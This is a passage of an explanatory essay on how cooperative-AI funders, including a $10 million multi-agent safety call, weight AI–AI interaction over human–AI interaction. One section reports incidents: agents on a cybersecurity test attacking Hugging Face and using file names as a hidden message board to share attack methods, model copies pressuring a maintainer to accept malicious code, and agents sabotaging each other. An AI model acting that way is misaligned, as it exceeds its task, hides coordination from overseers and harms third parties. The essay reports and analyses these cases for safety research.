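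The Cooperative AI Foundation returned to the subject in July 2026, when it held a workshop in Seoul with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies. The foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes several projects already in use. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025, has an AI chatbot interview citizens about a problem and draft a policy proposal. Citizens confirm that the summary matches their experience before the party receives it, and proposals with enough support may reach parliament. The party won eleven seats in Japan's lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote.

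Developers in Singapore built Habermolt, a system in which an AI agent learns a person's views and argues for them in online discussions. It is close to the digital representatives that Jarrett and colleagues proposed, but users can also read what their agent said and correct it.

Team Mirai takes no position on divisive questions and puts them to a direct vote. Workshop participants also thought AI was less useful when people want opposing things. This is a problem for the foundation, because it only funds tools that deal with conflicting interests. In a closing poll on 33 statements, participants agreed most widely that the incentives of real politics would defeat most of today's tools. Only 57 people took part, but many of them build or use such tools, so their pessimism should be taken seriously.

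The foundation's events also gave some attention to people who deal directly with AI systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Tan Zhi-Xuan of the National University of Singapore presented research on institutions that could support large-scale cooperation between AI and people.

### The $10 million call

In June 2026 the foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (a research funder) and ARIA (a British government research agency) invited proposals for up to $10 million of research, more than twice the combined value of the 17 earlier grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

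The funding is for research on the safety of large numbers of AI agents that different people or organisations have built and deployed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that millions of agents will soon negotiate and trade with each other, while most safety tests still cover one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names the 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired the call.

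Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists four groups of topics: realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust each other, and methods of oversight. People appear mainly as overseers. For example, researchers might design displays that help a person see how a population of agents is organised and trace a failure to the agents that caused it. The list also includes credentials that would prove someone is human. It includes no research direction on how people negotiate with agents or respond to their offers.

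The call also excludes many topics, which the Cooperative AI Foundation lists in *Out-of-Scope Topics*. One is "AI for human cooperation", including mediation and tools for democratic institutions. Another is agentic inequality, the gap between people with powerful agents and people without them, which Hammond and colleagues had raised in the ethics section of the 2025 report. The call also excludes simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma unless researchers can show how the results would extend to realistic agents.

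The table compares the 2025 grant rules with the 2026 call.

| Arrangement | 2025 grant rules | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent with Peter's agent** | In scope | In scope as part of a larger system, but usually not if the tests stop at two agents |
| **Ruth with Peter's agent** | Meets the definition, but has no area of its own | No research direction covers it |
| **Ruth with her own assistant** | Generally not considered | Excluded as single-agent safety |
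| **Ruth with Peter, through an AI mediator** | In scope if it deals with their conflicting interests | Excluded |

The partners say a topic may have been excluded because it has other channels of support, concerns individual systems, or is not technical enough. They don't say which reason applies to mediators, but the first is the most likely, since the foundation's own grant page invites work on them. The call is also a joint project, so its limits may reflect what the partners could agree on more than what the foundation cares about. Even so, available funding is now heavily weighted towards AI–AI interaction.

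### Why interacting agents attract support

Part of the attraction is that machines may be able to cooperate in ways people can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, propose a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. They expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and more important, and they argue that AI agents differ from the players game theorists usually study, which creates difficulties and opportunities. The foundation gave Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University $500,000. Only a project at Stanford received as much.

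The dispute over the well illustrates one opportunity. Suppose Ruth and Peter each hand the decision to a program that can read the other's code. Ruth's program rations if Peter's is identical to it, and otherwise draws freely. If Peter submits an identical program, both ration and he gets 1. If he submits any other program, Ruth's draws freely, and he gets 0 by drawing freely or −0.5 by rationing. His best choice is to submit the same program, so both neighbours ration without a valve, a contract or a second summer. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described such arrangements in 2004.

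The rule is fragile, because a program that differed by a single comma would fail the test, and Peter would also need proof that Ruth's program was the one in charge. Researchers can try to fix these problems for programs, but they can't fix them for Ruth herself, because she has no code to show. Conitzer argued in a talk, summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), that AI systems could have grounds for cooperation that are impossible among people.

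Such progress would not help Ruth deal with Peter's agent. It could make her position worse, because an agent that gets firm guarantees from other agents has less reason to bargain with a person who can't provide them. Dafoe has a similar worry about people being left behind as trading partners.

Failures between agents also became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers described the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August.

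In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, drew lessons from this case and two others. He reports that the agents broke into an internal software system and used file names in it as a hidden message board. They shared attack methods there, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Anderson argues that a group can therefore be dangerous even if each agent would be fairly safe alone. He notes that the 2025 report had warned of groups with dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member has.

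Anderson also thinks many copies can go wrong at once, because they see the same files and websites and may react in the same way. He expects rogue groups to have ambitious goals, since an agent with a large goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit others. He admits the evidence for this is mixed, because the OpenAI agents kept to the modest goal of doing well on their test.

Training agents against one failure may cause another. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. But agents that hold firmly to their own instructions can also be dangerous. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents told to convert the same software into different programming languages often sabotaged each other.

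The case shows that groups of agents can coordinate without permission, but it is weaker evidence of how much the group changed its members. Anderson notes that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals, so the attack isn't a good guide to how often agents would coordinate like this in normal use. The attack happened a month after the $10 million call opened, so it can't explain the call's focus, though it will probably make similar funding easier to justify.

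People played important parts in the other two incidents Anderson describes. In one, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the other, a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, another of Anthropic's models. Anderson's lessons are about how agents affect each other, but the Mythos attack also depended on whether the maintainer gave in, and tests with only agents wouldn't show how likely that was.

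### Funders closer to human–AI teaming

The Foresight Institute, the foundation's partner in Seoul, gives people a larger place in its own calls. In its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, it asks for better norms, laws, rights and institutions so that people and AI systems can interact safely. Its *Safe multi agent scenarios* covers interactions between human, artificial or hybrid agents whose goals may conflict. Research on Ruth and Peter's agent would fit either call.

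Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* comes closest to teaming. The institute seeks evidence and working tools to help people decide when to keep control and when to delegate to AI. Ruth, for instance, might want to approve every quota herself but let her agent choose the pumping hours. The institute warns that people may be unable to take back some kinds of control, but that insisting on control everywhere may waste some of AI's benefits.

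This research would help people divide decisions between themselves and a machine, but the institute doesn't specifically ask how people and machines can work well together on a shared task. None of the safety funders covered here has a programme on that question. The kitchen experiment by Strouse and colleagues came from DeepMind, which is now a partner in the $10 million call on agents.
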